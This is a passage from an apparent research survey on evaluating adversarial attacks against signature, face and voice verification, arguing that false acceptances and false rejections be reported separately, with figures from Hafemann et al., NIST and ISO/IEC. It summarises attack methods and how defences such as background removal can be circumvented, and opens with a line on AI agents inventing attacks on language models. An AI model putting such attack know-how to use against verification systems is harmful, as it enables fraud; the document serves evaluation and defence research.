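These figures are all for models from 2025 or earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what they can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents invented attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

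## Experiments on handwritten signature verification

AutoAttack and the tools that search for adaptive attacks give one figure per model, which does not separate rejected genuine signatures from accepted forgeries. The evidence on signature verifiers therefore comes from a few experiments that researchers designed by hand. In 2019, Hafemann and colleagues tried both to get genuine signatures rejected and to get forgeries accepted by the same verifiers, using several attacks and several levels of attacker knowledge.

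### The design of the 2019 experiment

The signatures came from four collections: MCYT-75 (75 signers), CEDAR (55), GPDS-160 (160) and the Brazilian PUC-PR (60). In each collection, Hafemann and colleagues enrolled some of the signers in the system and reserved the others as data for the attacker.

The experiments compared two ways of turning a signature image into numbers. SigNet is a neural network trained to tell signers apart. CLBP is a handcrafted method that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and counts how often each pattern of lighter and darker neighbours occurs. Each user had a separate classifier trained on the features from one of these methods, in either a linear or an RBF version. The RBF version scores a signature by how close its features are to those of stored training examples.

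The experiments used one decision threshold for all users in a collection, set at the equal error rate (EER) before any attack. On skilled forgeries, the EER was between 5.22% and 12.03% with SigNet and between 19.61% and 28.01% with CLBP. A separate threshold for each user would have cut the EER of SigNet with the RBF classifier on CEDAR from 11.82% to 4.52%. The common threshold was therefore too strict for some signers, making it easier for an attack to get their genuine signatures rejected, and too lenient for others, making it easier to get forgeries accepted.

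For each enrolled user, the researchers picked one genuine signature, one random forgery and one skilled forgery that all four combinations of features and classifier had judged correctly. The reported percentages imply about 173 images of each type. They then ran four attacks on every image:

- **FGM** took a single step of fixed length.
- **C&W** searched for the smallest change that worked, with no upper limit on its size.
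- **Simulated annealing** added random noise and kept it if the score moved the right way. Early in the search, it often kept noise that made things worse, to avoid getting stuck.
- **The decision-based attack** started from an image that already got the wrong answer and moved it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that preserved the wrong answer.

The last two need no gradients, and each had at most 1,000 steps.

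### How the verdict depends on the error and the attack

The table gives attack success rates against SigNet with the RBF classifier when the attacker knew the whole system.

| Attack | Genuine signatures rejected | Random forgeries accepted | Skilled forgeries accepted | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 98.25% | 0.57% | 19.65% | 39.5% |
| C&W | 100% | 94.83% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.83% | 0% | 1.73% | 33.5% |
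| Decision-based | 100% | 0% | 1.73% | 33.9% |

A paper that reported only FGM on random forgeries could claim 99.4% robust accuracy, because the attack got one of 174 forgeries accepted. For the same verifier and threshold, robust accuracy would be 1.75% with FGM on genuine signatures and 5.17% with C&W on random forgeries.

The averages are misleading too. FGM's success rate wasn't near its 39.5% average on any of the three types of signature, though that average makes the verifier look moderately vulnerable. The average also depends on the mix of test images. If the evaluator averages the two kinds of forgery and then gives genuine signatures and forgeries equal weight, FGM's average rises to 54.2%. With ten random forgeries for every genuine signature and no skilled forgeries, it falls to 9.5%. Random forgeries take no effort to collect, so a test set can easily end up dominated by them.

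Pooling results across collections also hides differences. C&W got every random forgery accepted in three of the four collections, but it succeeded on 88.75% in GPDS-160, where it failed nine times.

These rates also exclude the errors the verifier makes without any attack. On GPDS-160, FGM succeeded on 16.25% of the tested skilled forgeries, all of which the verifier had rejected before the attack. The verifier's EER there was 6.80%, so it would accept about that share of skilled forgeries without an attack. Counting both, it would accept roughly 22% of skilled forgeries under attack, if the selected forgeries were typical. They may have been easier than average for the verifier, since the test included only forgeries that even the weak CLBP classifiers judged correctly.

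### How much each attack had to change

C&W's near-perfect success can also be misleading, because an attack with no limit on the size of its changes can in principle turn a forgery into a copy of a genuine signature. Hafemann and colleagues therefore measured the noise as the root mean square error (RMSE) between the original and altered images. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an RMSE of 5 means that they changed by about 5. The averages below cover only successful attacks against the same verifier as before.

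| Attack | Genuine signatures rejected | Random forgeries accepted | Skilled forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 4.06 | 4.70 | 4.08 |
| C&W | 1.40 | 6.55 | 3.62 |
| Simulated annealing | 5.17 | no successes | 3.17 |
| Decision-based | 3.02 | no successes | 1.18 |

With C&W, the strongest attack, getting a random forgery accepted took almost five times as much noise as getting a genuine signature rejected. The two errors still differed under this attack, but in the amount of noise needed instead of the success rate.

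The noise figures also affect how to interpret FGM's 0.57%. FGM's step had an L2 length of 1,000, so on images of 150 × 220 = 33,000 pixels its RMSE could not exceed 1,000 / √33,000, or about 5.5. C&W needed an average RMSE of 6.55 for random forgeries. FGM probably could not have succeeded on many of these images, whatever the direction of its step. For these images, the difference between FGM's and C&W's results therefore partly reflects their different perturbation budgets.

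That explanation doesn't apply to skilled forgeries. C&W needed an average noise level of only 3.62, well within FGM's limit, yet FGM succeeded on fewer than one in five, so the attack itself was weak. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to report the attack's success rate at each noise level for each type of error.

Averaging distortion over only the successful attacks makes weak attacks look better than they are. The decision-based attack has the lowest RMSE on skilled forgeries, 1.18, but it succeeded on only three of 173 images, which were probably already close to the threshold. FGM's RMSE of 4.70 on random forgeries comes from a single image.

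Hafemann and colleagues concluded that attacks on signatures need far more noise than attacks on object recognition, for which they cite an RMSE of 0.004 for C&W on ImageNet. This comparison may mix two scales. Carlini and Wagner used pixel values between 0 and 1, and on that scale 0.004 corresponds to about 1.0 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the scales were mixed, causing a false rejection takes only slightly more noise than fooling an ImageNet classifier, and getting a random forgery accepted takes about six times as much. Hafemann and colleagues' observation that people can often see the noise on an accepted forgery doesn't depend on this comparison.

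False acceptance is harder to cause than false rejection, and the reason isn't settled. One likely reason is that a verifier accepts only a small part of all possible images. Moving a genuine signature away from the user's references in almost any direction lowers its score, whereas a forgery has to move towards them. One genuine signature in the experiment scored only 0.13 above the threshold, and a single FGM step took it to 0.79 below. This explanation suits the RBF classifier well, since its score depends on closeness to stored examples. But the linear classifier gave nearly the same results, with FGM succeeding on 99.42% of genuine signatures, 1.15% of random forgeries and 28.90% of skilled ones, so the choice of classifier can't be the main cause.

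The experiment used one threshold per collection, so it doesn't show how far the balance would shift if a bank raised the threshold to keep out fraud.

All the attacks altered digital images. Someone who prints noise over a signature on paper can only add ink, and in early trials Hafemann and colleagues found that this restriction alone raised the noise needed by about 50%. A camera or scanner would also shift and rotate the image slightly, which usually requires larger changes.

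### Attackers who don't have the whole system

An outsider is unlikely to have a bank's classifiers or its customers' reference signatures. In a second test, the attacker knew SigNet but had to train substitute classifiers, using other signatures by the targeted person and signatures by people outside the system. In a third, the attacker also had to train a substitute for SigNet on signatures by different people. The attacker made adversarial examples against the substitutes and submitted them to the real system.

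| Attack | Full knowledge | Substitute classifiers | Substitute network and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, genuine signatures rejected | 98.25% | 97.66% | 64.37% |
| C&W, genuine signatures rejected | 100% | 91.81% | 9.20% |
| FGM, random forgeries accepted | 0.57% | 0% | 0% |
| C&W, random forgeries accepted | 94.83% | 74.71% | 0% |
| FGM, skilled forgeries accepted | 19.65% | 19.08% | 1.72% |
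| C&W, skilled forgeries accepted | 100% | 83.24% | 1.72% |

The last column uses a version of SigNet trained on signatures from about half as many people, so the attacker's knowledge is not the only difference between it and the other columns. Still, the drop is too large for the smaller training set to be a likely explanation.

The stronger attack depends on how much the attacker knows. With full knowledge, C&W was at least as good as FGM on every type of signature. Against an unknown network, FGM caused seven times as many false rejections. C&W stops soon after it crosses the substitute's threshold, and the real system's threshold differs slightly. FGM takes a much larger step than necessary, which often moves the image past both thresholds. An evaluator who chose C&W because it is the strongest white-box attack would therefore have reported 9.20%, while the one-step FGM attack achieved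 64.37%.

C&W has a setting that controls how far past the threshold its examples go. Hafemann and colleagues used one value throughout, and a higher one might have helped the examples work on the real system. The zeros for random forgeries in the last column show only that these attacks failed, and an outsider might still succeed with a different attack.

The evidence is much stronger for false rejection. With a single gradient step, an attacker who knew neither the classifiers nor the network caused almost two-thirds of genuine signatures to be rejected.

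### Why handcrafted features scored 0%

CLBP has no useful gradient because it records whether each neighbouring pixel is darker than the central one, and a small change usually leaves the pattern as it was and occasionally flips it. FGM and C&W need a gradient, so Hafemann and colleagues used only the two gradient-free attacks on CLBP. When the attacker had full knowledge and the classifier was RBF, both attacks caused 100% of genuine signatures to be rejected, but 0% of forgeries, random or skilled, were accepted.

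The same two attacks also scored 0% on random forgeries against SigNet, where C&W succeeded on 94.83%. Their 0% rates against the older method are therefore weak evidence that it resists forgers better than a neural network.

The decision-based attack's 0% success rate is especially uninformative. The attack has to start from an image that the verifier accepts, and any genuine signature by the targeted person would do. It can then only reduce the distance to the forgery. Because the experiment set no limit on noise, an attack with such a starting point would always have counted as a success, even if the final image looked nothing like the forgery. The 0% rate therefore implies that the attack never had an accepted image to start from. This was a result of the researchers' setup, since an attacker with full knowledge has the user's reference signatures.

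Simulated annealing probably failed for a different reason. The RBF score hardly changes far from the stored examples, so adding random noise doesn't reveal which direction to search.

The features don't seem to be robust. With a linear classifier on the same CLBP features, the two attacks got between 37% and 46% of forgeries accepted, with an average RMSE of about 1.2 or less. Hafemann and colleagues left out methods that estimate gradients because they expected them to work poorly on such a discontinuous function. They also didn't try replacing the comparisons with a smooth approximation, as BPDA would. An attacker may not even need to alter a forgery, because the CLBP verifiers with the RBF classifier had EERs of 19.61% to 27.03%, which means that at the equal-error threshold they accept roughly a fifth to a quarter of unaltered skilled forgeries.

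The 100% false-rejection rate is also misleading, but in the opposite direction. The decision-based attack reached it with an average RMSE of only 10⁻⁹. In the blank background of a signature image, every pixel equals its neighbours, so a change of any size can break the ties and alter the patterns. But the researchers stored pixel values as decimal numbers. Saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round each value to a whole number and completely undo changes this small, so an attacker who had to submit such a file could not use this weakness. Simulated annealing also reached 100%, but with a larger average RMSE of 0.36, so some of its examples might survive rounding.

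### Defences that helped with one error

Hafemann and colleagues tested two forms of adversarial training on SigNet: the PGD-style training that Mądry and colleagues had proposed, and ensemble adversarial training, which used FGM examples made partly for other networks. Both changed only the training of the network and left the per-user classifiers alone. The next table gives success rates with full knowledge and the RBF classifier. Its undefended figures differ from those above because it uses the version of SigNet trained on fewer people.

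| Attack | No defence | Ensemble adversarial training | PGD-style adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, genuine signatures rejected | 100% | 90.23% | 89.08% |
| FGM, random forgeries accepted | 1.72% | 2.30% | 2.30% |
| FGM, skilled forgeries accepted | 34.48% | 22.99% | 45.98% |
| C&W, genuine signatures rejected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C&W, random forgeries accepted | 95.98% | 93.10% | 97.70% |
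| C&W, skilled forgeries accepted | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing only FGM on genuine signatures would suggest that PGD-style training gave a modest improvement, while testing only FGM on skilled forgeries would suggest that it made the verifier worse, since the defended verifier accepted 20 more of the 174 forgeries. Under C&W, the defence seems to have no effect.

The results are more consistent when measured by the amount of noise C&W needed. PGD-style training raised the average RMSE of the noise from about 1.4 to about 3.3 for genuine signatures, from 6.27 to 11.49 for random forgeries and from 3.32 to 7.00 for skilled ones. Causing either type of error therefore took roughly twice as much noise. A success rate without a limit on noise couldn't show this, because C&W made larger changes until it succeeded.

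FGM's success on skilled forgeries therefore more likely rose because the attack worked better than because the verifier became weaker. Adversarial training often makes gradients point more reliably towards an error, which helps a one-step attack. The results for each collection fit this explanation. FGM's success rate on skilled forgeries rose from 30.00% to 66.67% on PUC-PR and from 40.74% to 55.56% on CEDAR, the two collections where C&W still needed an RMSE of less than 5. On MCYT-75, where C&W needed an RMSE of 9.85, FGM's success rate stayed at 35.14%. If this explanation is right, FGM had understated how vulnerable the undefended verifier was.

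The researchers also tried removing the background after the attack. Otsu's method picks a brightness cutoff that separates ink from paper and blanks out everything fainter. Against C&W, it looked like a strong defence:

| C&W with full knowledge of the classifier | No background removal | Background removal | Background removal and PGD-style training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signatures rejected | 100% | 22.41% | 75.86% |
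| Random forgeries accepted | 95.98% | 0% | 62.64% |
| Skilled forgeries accepted | 100% | 14.37% | 84.48% |

Background removal reduced the success rate of both gradient-free attacks on genuine signatures from at least 98% to less than 1%. It was much less effective against FGM, which still caused 86.21% of genuine signatures to be rejected.

In this test, combining the two defences worked much worse than background removal alone. Adversarial training forces C&W to make larger changes, which are more likely to be darker than the cutoff and so survive background removal. Each defence looked useful separately, but the low figures for background removal depended on the attack stopping at tiny, faint changes.

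None of these attacks took the background removal into account. Hafemann and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about it can change only pixels darker than the cutoff, so they say it can't count as a robust defence. They didn't run that attack, so the experiment doesn't measure the verifier's robust accuracy with background removal against an informed attacker.

Cleaning the background is also a standard preparation step. de Moura and colleagues still used Otsu's method in 2026, and Hafemann and colleagues applied it to every signature before the attack. An attacker who uploads a picture of a cheque alters the image before the system prepares it, so the cleaning would run on the altered picture. For that attacker, the rates with background removal are the more realistic starting point, and the relevant test is an attack designed to account for the cleaning.

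### Later attacks on altered images

Later studies added stronger and more practical attacks, but no later study appears to report both errors separately under attacks adapted to a defence.

*Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the closest match to an attack that Hafemann and colleagues had only described. The method changes only the strokes of a signature, not the blank paper around them. It uses no gradients, and repeatedly adjusts where the changes go and how strong they are. Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 92.1% against a leading verifier, and the attack also got past background cleaning, which had stopped almost all earlier ones. This confirms that cleaning is a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it. However, the 92.1% doesn't separate false acceptances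 from false rejections, and the 2019 results show that very different verifiers could produce such a figure.

Guo and colleagues concentrated on false acceptance. Their target, also called SigNet, is a different network from the one Hafemann and colleagues used. It takes two signatures, computes a vector for each, and accepts the pair if the distance D between the vectors is at most τ. The attacker starts with a forgery and has a good image of a genuine signature to compare it with. The attack minimises a weighted sum of four quantities:

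- the ratio D/τ, which counts only while D is above τ;
- the total change to the forged image;
- the difference in style between the two signatures, measured by how strongly the network's features occur together;
- the roughness of the image, which penalises isolated specks.

The attack succeeded on 99.71% of forged pairs from CEDAR and 82.93% of those from a collection of Bengali signatures. Without the style and smoothness terms, which the researchers borrowed from image style transfer, the rates were 92.32% and 65.02%.

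Guo and colleagues also ran six standard attacks to try to get genuine signatures rejected and forgeries accepted. On CEDAR, FGM with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and C&W in its better setting each got all the genuine signatures rejected but none of the forgeries accepted. No standard attack got more than 2.01% of forgeries accepted in any setting tested.

They attribute the zeros to the nature of signature images, in which noise stands out against blank paper and disturbs the network's overall impression of the signature. But limiting PGD to the ink left its false-acceptance rate at 0%, so noise on the background can't be the whole explanation. A fault in the attacks is also possible. All the standard attacks used the contrastive loss with which the network had learned. In its usual form, this loss for two signatures by different people is

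½ · max(0, m − D)²,

where m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero whenever D exceeds m, and so is its gradient. An attack that tries to increase this loss for a forgery beyond the margin has no direction to follow, much as large logits can leave PGD stuck. Whether this happened depends on the distances in the test, which Guo and colleagues don't report.

The comparison was uneven in other ways. The researchers limited every iterative attack to 50 steps and ran C&W with only two fixed values of its constant c instead of searching for the best one. Their own attack had no fixed perturbation budget, only a penalty on the total change, and they didn't report noise figures alongside its success rates. The experiment shows convincingly that false acceptance is possible against this network, but it is weaker evidence that standard attacks can't achieve it, especially since C&W had done so against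 a different signature verifier in 2019.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on a 7:3 mix of ordinary data and adversarial examples and attacked it again. The attack's success rate fell to 93.70% on CEDAR and from 82.93% to 51.80% on the Bengali signatures. They report no false-rejection figures for the retrained network, so the improvement on the Bengali signatures could have come with more rejections of genuine ones.

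Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, trained a second network to cause both false rejections and false acceptances. It alters an image in a single pass, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, and learns to push matching pairs apart and pull non-matching pairs together. Training the network requires full access to the verifier, but the attack itself requires none.

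For the signature verifiers, they report only accuracy over all pairs. Under attack, it fell from 100% to 50.0% for SigNet, from 98.2% to 32.4% for SigScatNet, and from 97.0% to 50.1% for a third verifier. If half the pairs are genuine and half forged, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the false rejection and false acceptance rates. At 50.0% accuracy, those two rates add up to 100%, so SigNet may have rejected every pair, accepted every pair, or made some mix of the two errors.

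The SigScatNet result is more informative. If we again assume equal numbers of pairs, an accuracy of 32.4% means that the two error rates add up to about 135%. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 35%, which means the attack caused both kinds of error on that verifier.

Zhao and colleagues report separate scores for matching and non-matching pairs on their main target, a similar verifier that checks whether the same person filled in two ballot marks. The attack lowered the average score of matching pairs by 12.47 but raised that of non-matching pairs by only 2.70. The same asymmetry appears on signatures, but it doesn't hold for every attack. A black-box attack that estimated gradients from repeated queries lowered the matching average by 0.09 and raised the non-matching average by 1.11.

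The test also altered both images in every pair. In signature verification, one image is normally the bank's reference, and changing it requires access to the bank's records. Hafemann and colleagues class that as an insider's attack. Someone who only submits a cheque controls one image, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test that case.

Another method, *DR-SigAttack*, trains a substitute model to give more weight to stroke shapes, then uses its gradients to make adversarial examples that also work on other verifiers. In tests on three signature collections, the attack kept high success rates against several defences. It can move an image with or against the gradient, so in principle it could cause a verifier either to accept a forgery or to reject a genuine signature, but the main result doesn't separate the two errors.

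### Robot-drawn and generated forgeries

Some attackers produce a new forgery instead of altering an existing image. The perturbation budget then doesn't apply, because there is no original forgery to stay close to, and the only relevant error is false acceptance.

*Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-Independent Signature Verification* (Bird, 2022) tested a verifier that was 87.12% accurate on human signatures against forgeries from three sources. Two were pen-holding robots, the Line-us arm and the iDraw 2.0 plotter. A program reduced a genuine CEDAR signature to its centre line and converted the line into pen movements. The robot drew the signature on paper, and Bird scanned it and submitted it to the verifier. The third source was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Bird then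 trained the verifier for one more pass on 25 further forgeries from each source and repeated the test.

| Source of the forgeries | Accepted before retraining | Accepted after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Line-us robot | 6 of 25 (24%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| iDraw 2.0 robot | 8 of 25 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| GAN, small test | 10 of 25 (40%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| GAN, large test | 297 of 1,000 (29.7%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

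The robot tests are too small to support precise rates. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 52% for 8 successes in 25 attempts, and about 2% to 25% for 2 in 25. For the Line-us arm, the interval before retraining begins at about 12%, which is no higher than the verifier's ordinary error rate of 12.88%. The GAN test is large enough that the fall from 29.7% to 5% is clearly real.

The forgeries used to test the retrained verifier came from the same robots and the same GAN as those it had just learned to reject. A forger could instead retrain the GAN against the updated verifier or change how the robot draws. Bird also gives no figure for genuine signatures after retraining. The robots had traced genuine signatures, and Bird labelled the tracings as forgeries, so the verifier learned to reject images that closely resemble genuine signatures. That could easily raise false rejections,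 and the test wouldn't have detected it.

More recent generators do much better than Bird's. *Block induced signature generative adversarial network (BISGAN)* (2026) reports that 88% to 100% of its forgeries fooled the verifiers, at least 12% more than earlier GAN methods. It focuses on improving the network that makes the forgeries, whereas earlier work on signatures mostly used GANs to improve the verifier or to produce extra training data. Like Bird's, these rates don't measure how many genuine signatures the same verifiers reject, and a lenient threshold could explain part of the forgeries' success.

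## How tests of face, voice and image systems count the two errors

Studies of signature verifiers seldom report both the forgeries accepted and the genuine signatures rejected by the same defended system. Testers of face and voice systems report both kinds of error more often, partly because either kind harms their customers, such as banks and border agencies.

### Impersonation and evasion in face verification

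A face verifier compares two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. An impersonation attack gets it to accept photographs of two different people, which is a false acceptance. An evasion attack gets it to reject two photographs of the same person, which is a false rejection. Some researchers call evasion "obfuscation" or "dodging". Elsewhere in machine learning, "evasion" means any attack on a trained model, as opposed to one that corrupts its training data, so a claim of robustness to evasion may refer to either error.

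Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, tested both errors on one verifier, with the threshold at the equal error rate. They used two attacks. They ran C&W against a version of the network that classifies faces into 500 identities. The other, a deep-feature attack, alters a photograph until the network's internal description of it resembles that of another person, without changing any pixel value by more than δ (on a scale of 0 to 255). In each test they replaced one photograph of the pair with its altered version.

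| Attack | Different people accepted, before → after | Same person rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-feature, targeted, δ = 5 | 4.0% → 92.8% | 5.4% → 18.9% |
| Deep-feature, targeted, δ = 10 | 4.4% → 93.6% | 4.3% → 26.2% |
| Deep-feature, untargeted, δ = 5 | 19.9% → 81.5% | 4.1% → 9.9% |
| C&W, targeted | 50.5% → 34.9% | 4.0% → 17.1% |
| C&W, untargeted | 8.0% → 9.3% | 4.0% → 6.2% |

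The deep-feature attack caused false acceptance far more easily than false rejection, the reverse of the signature results. The attack's design probably explains much of this. It made each photograph resemble somebody else, and Massoli and colleagues reused the same photographs to test evasion. Nothing in the attack pushed a photograph away from other pictures of the same person. The 18.9% is therefore a by-product of an impersonation attack, and an attack that directly lowered the similarity to those other pictures would probably cause more false rejections.

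An attack's success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. When Massoli and colleagues counted any change in the closest match in a database of 500 people, the untargeted deep-feature attack succeeded on 96.8% of photographs. In the verification test, the same attack raised the share of genuine pairs rejected only from 4.1% to 9.9%. The two results can differ because a photograph can be closest to the wrong person and still be similar enough to the right one to pass verification.

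At the equal error rate, the verifier should wrongly accept about 4% of pairs, but it accepted 50.5% of the pairs for the targeted C&W test before the attack, so those pairs can't have been typical. Without this baseline, the 34.9% accepted after the attack would look like a moderately successful impersonation attack, even though fewer pairs passed than before.

In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) sort eight attacks by goal. Four aim at evasion, three at impersonation and one at both. They also list the data and attacks used to test eleven defences, but not whether those attacks aimed at evasion or impersonation, so readers can't tell from the survey how often researchers test defences against each.

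The list allows a rough guess. Five of the eleven defences were tested on general images such as handwritten digits, where neither error arises. Nine were tested against FGM, which Kilany and Mahfouz class as an evasion attack, and none against any of the three attacks they class purely as impersonation. But these labels are loose, since FGM can raise or lower a similarity score. The list also includes a detector built by Massoli and colleagues, who report its results separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, but not for impersonation and evasion.

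### One error rate for each kind of fake

A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor with something physical, such as a silicone mask or a photograph on a tablet screen. The international standard for testing detectors of such attacks is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). It covers only what happens at the sensor, so it doesn't apply to someone who edits an image file, but robustness researchers could use the same measures. The two main ones are:

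- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of attacks, all made with the same kind of fake, that the detector takes for genuine.
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks.

The first definition applies to one kind of fake at a time, so a tester who pools several kinds isn't reporting an APCER. Fake fingerprints made from one material by one method, for example, form a single kind. To summarise a detector's performance against attackers with a given level of skill and resources, the tester uses the APCER for the kind of fake that succeeded most often.

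ISO/IEC illustrate why the worst case matters with two detectors and ten kinds of fake. The first detector catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each kind. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets past the first detector every time, so its worst-case APCER is 100%, compared with 15% for the second. The first is preferable only if something else keeps attackers from using the tenth kind.

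Even the worst-case figure can overstate a detector's security. Suppose an attacker can try all ten kinds of fake on the second detector, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one fake gets through is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. For the same reason, AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, is stricter than counting only the failures caused by the single most successful attack.

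ISO/IEC also warn that a nonzero APCER proves only that a kind of fake can work. A tester with more experience or better materials might get a higher rate, and rates from different laboratories aren't necessarily comparable.

For complete verification systems, which check both that the sample is real and that it matches, the standard has separate measures for impostors who get accepted and for people who deliberately get themselves rejected. The example for the second group is a device's legitimate owner who is forced to unlock it and wants the attempt to fail, so the person treated as the attacker is the one the rejection protects.

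The 2023 edition also introduced a combined measure that adds the share of impostor attacks accepted to the share of genuine users rejected at the same threshold. A system that accepts everybody or rejects everybody gets a poor score of 100%. But the sum gives both errors equal weight and doesn't show how much each contributes. A total of 30% could mean that the system accepts 28% of impostor attacks and rejects 2% of genuine users, or the reverse.

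### NIST's tests of face detectors

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied these measures to 82 algorithms from 45 developers, using about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,218 ordinary photographs. The algorithms had to judge each image without special sensors or interaction with the person. All 82 looked for impersonation, but only 27 also looked for evasion, such as wearing a mask to avoid recognition by a casino's cameras.

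In both tasks, a missed attack is one that the detector classifies as a genuine face. The tasks differ in whether the attacker then wants to be matched to somebody else or to nobody.

A developer could make one error look small by moving the detector's threshold, so Ngan and colleagues fix one error rate and measure the other. They report the share of attacks missed when the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, and the share of genuine photographs flagged when it misses 1% of attacks.

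The table shows the share of attacks missed at a 1% false alarm rate. It compares the best result for each task with the result from cyberlink-002, a single algorithm that performed both tasks. NIST kept two of the attack types secret.

| Attack | Best, impersonation | Best, evasion | cyberlink-002, impersonation | cyberlink-002, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% | 1% | 60% |
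| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% | 13% | 63% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% | 1.2% | 52% |

The two tasks used the same images of silicone masks and Type 4 attacks and nearly the same number of Type 7 images. The best evasion result comes from a smaller field of entrants, which may explain part of the difference between the tasks, but it can't explain cyberlink-002's results, because that developer's detector caught 99% of silicone masks in one task and 40% in the other. A buyer who saw only the impersonation figures would know very little about how well the product detects evasion.

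The rankings also depended on which error rate was held fixed. For the Type 1 attack, also undisclosed, the algorithm iproov-000 ranked first among the impersonation detectors when the limit was 1% missed attacks, and it flagged 6.9% of genuine photographs. When the limit was 1% false alarms, it didn't reach the top ten, so it must have missed at least 47% of the attacks. A developer could describe the same product as the best or as mediocre by choosing which figure to publish.

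Pooling the attack types would also have hidden problems. At a 1% false alarm rate, cyberlink-002 missed 18% of Type 1 impersonation attacks, 1% of silicone masks, 13% of Type 4 attacks and 1.2% of Type 7 attacks. The pooled miss rate is about 5%, because 70% of those images show Type 7 attacks.

Small changes to an attack could also raise error rates. Many detectors recognised a photograph held up to the camera when its edges or the person's hands were visible. When Ngan and colleagues zoomed in on the same 1,417 images until neither was visible, error rates rose for every algorithm. The detector idemia-011 went from missing none of the attacks to missing 2.8%.

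Two of NIST's rules would improve papers on adversarial detectors. NIST kept the test images on its own computers, which makes it harder to tune a detector to them. It also treated any image that an algorithm failed to process as a detected attack, so a failure on a fake counted as a correct detection, but a failure on a genuine photograph counted as a false alarm.

NIST did not try to design new attacks against the submitted algorithms, so its figures don't show how the algorithms would fare against an adaptive attacker. Nobody altered the genuine photographs to make the detectors flag them either, so BPCER measures how often the system wrongly flags ordinary users and doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a particular user rejected. A study of adversarial examples therefore also needs to measure the share of genuine samples rejected under attack.

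### A defence that only moves the threshold

The following example is hypothetical. A bank's signature verifier gives each signature a score and accepts it above 0.5. Researchers test it on 1,000 genuine signatures, 1,000 forgeries that an attacker has altered to get them accepted, and 1,000 genuine signatures altered to get them rejected. Each attack pushes the score as far as its perturbation budget allows. If they moved the threshold, they would get these results:

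| Threshold | Genuine signatures rejected, no attack | Attacked forgeries accepted | Attacked genuine signatures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 12% | 62% |

Now somebody proposes a "robust scoring layer" that subtracts 0.2 from every score but leaves the threshold at 0.5, so a signature needs an original score above 0.7 to pass. The inventors correctly report that false acceptance under attack has dropped from 40% to 12%. But the layer makes the verifier no better at telling genuine signatures from forgeries. Without any attack, the verifier now rejects 15% of genuine signatures instead of 2%, and an attacker who wants genuine signatures rejected succeeds 62% of the time instead of 30%.

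Few researchers would propose such an obvious trick on purpose, but retraining a network on extra forgeries can have the same effect without anyone noticing, because it may lower the scores of all signatures. This may have happened with the retrained network of Guo and colleagues.

A comparison at matched false rejection exposes the problem. The researchers adjust each system's threshold until it rejects the same share of unaltered genuine signatures, and only then compare false acceptance under attack. The next table adds a real defence, also invented, that does separate genuine signatures from attacked forgeries better:

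| Genuine signatures rejected, no attack | No defence | Scoring layer | Real defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 6% | 23% | 23% | 14% |
| 15% | 12% | 12% | 7% |

The scoring layer performs the same as the undefended verifier in every row. The real defence performs better than both in every row, although its 25% at the first threshold looks worse than the 12% advertised for the scoring layer. Reporting several rows is better than reporting one, because one system may be better at low false rejection rates and another at high ones. For attacks that aim to cause false rejections, researchers should instead compare the systems at thresholds where they accept the same share of unaltered forgeries.

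Biggio and colleagues made such a comparison in 2014 for a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. They kept acceptance of genuine users at 90% throughout, so any rise in the share of impostors accepted came entirely from the attack. That share was 0.1% for ordinary impostors, 10% for those with a perfect copy of the target's face, and about 70% for those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. These figures are pessimistic, because the researchers gave the impostor the target's own matching score instead of making fakes.

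Matching false alarm rates is hard with small samples. Arandelović (2014), in *A Framework for Improving the Performance of Verification Algorithms*, pointed out that when the permitted error rate is very low, almost all the data lie far from the threshold and are of little help in setting it. NIST had 21,218 genuine photographs, so a 1% false alarm rate rests on about 212 of them. In a signature test with 173 genuine samples, 1% is fewer than two signatures, and one unusual signature could move the threshold considerably. A study that small would do better to match at 5% or 10% and give a margin of error.

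### One cost for both errors in voice tests

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting synthetic, converted or replayed speech that attackers use to fool voice verification. The organisers combine a detector's two errors into a cost. For the main detection task of ASVspoof 5, the 2024 round, it was

cost(τ) = C_miss · (1 − π) · P_miss(τ) + C_fa · π · P_fa(τ).

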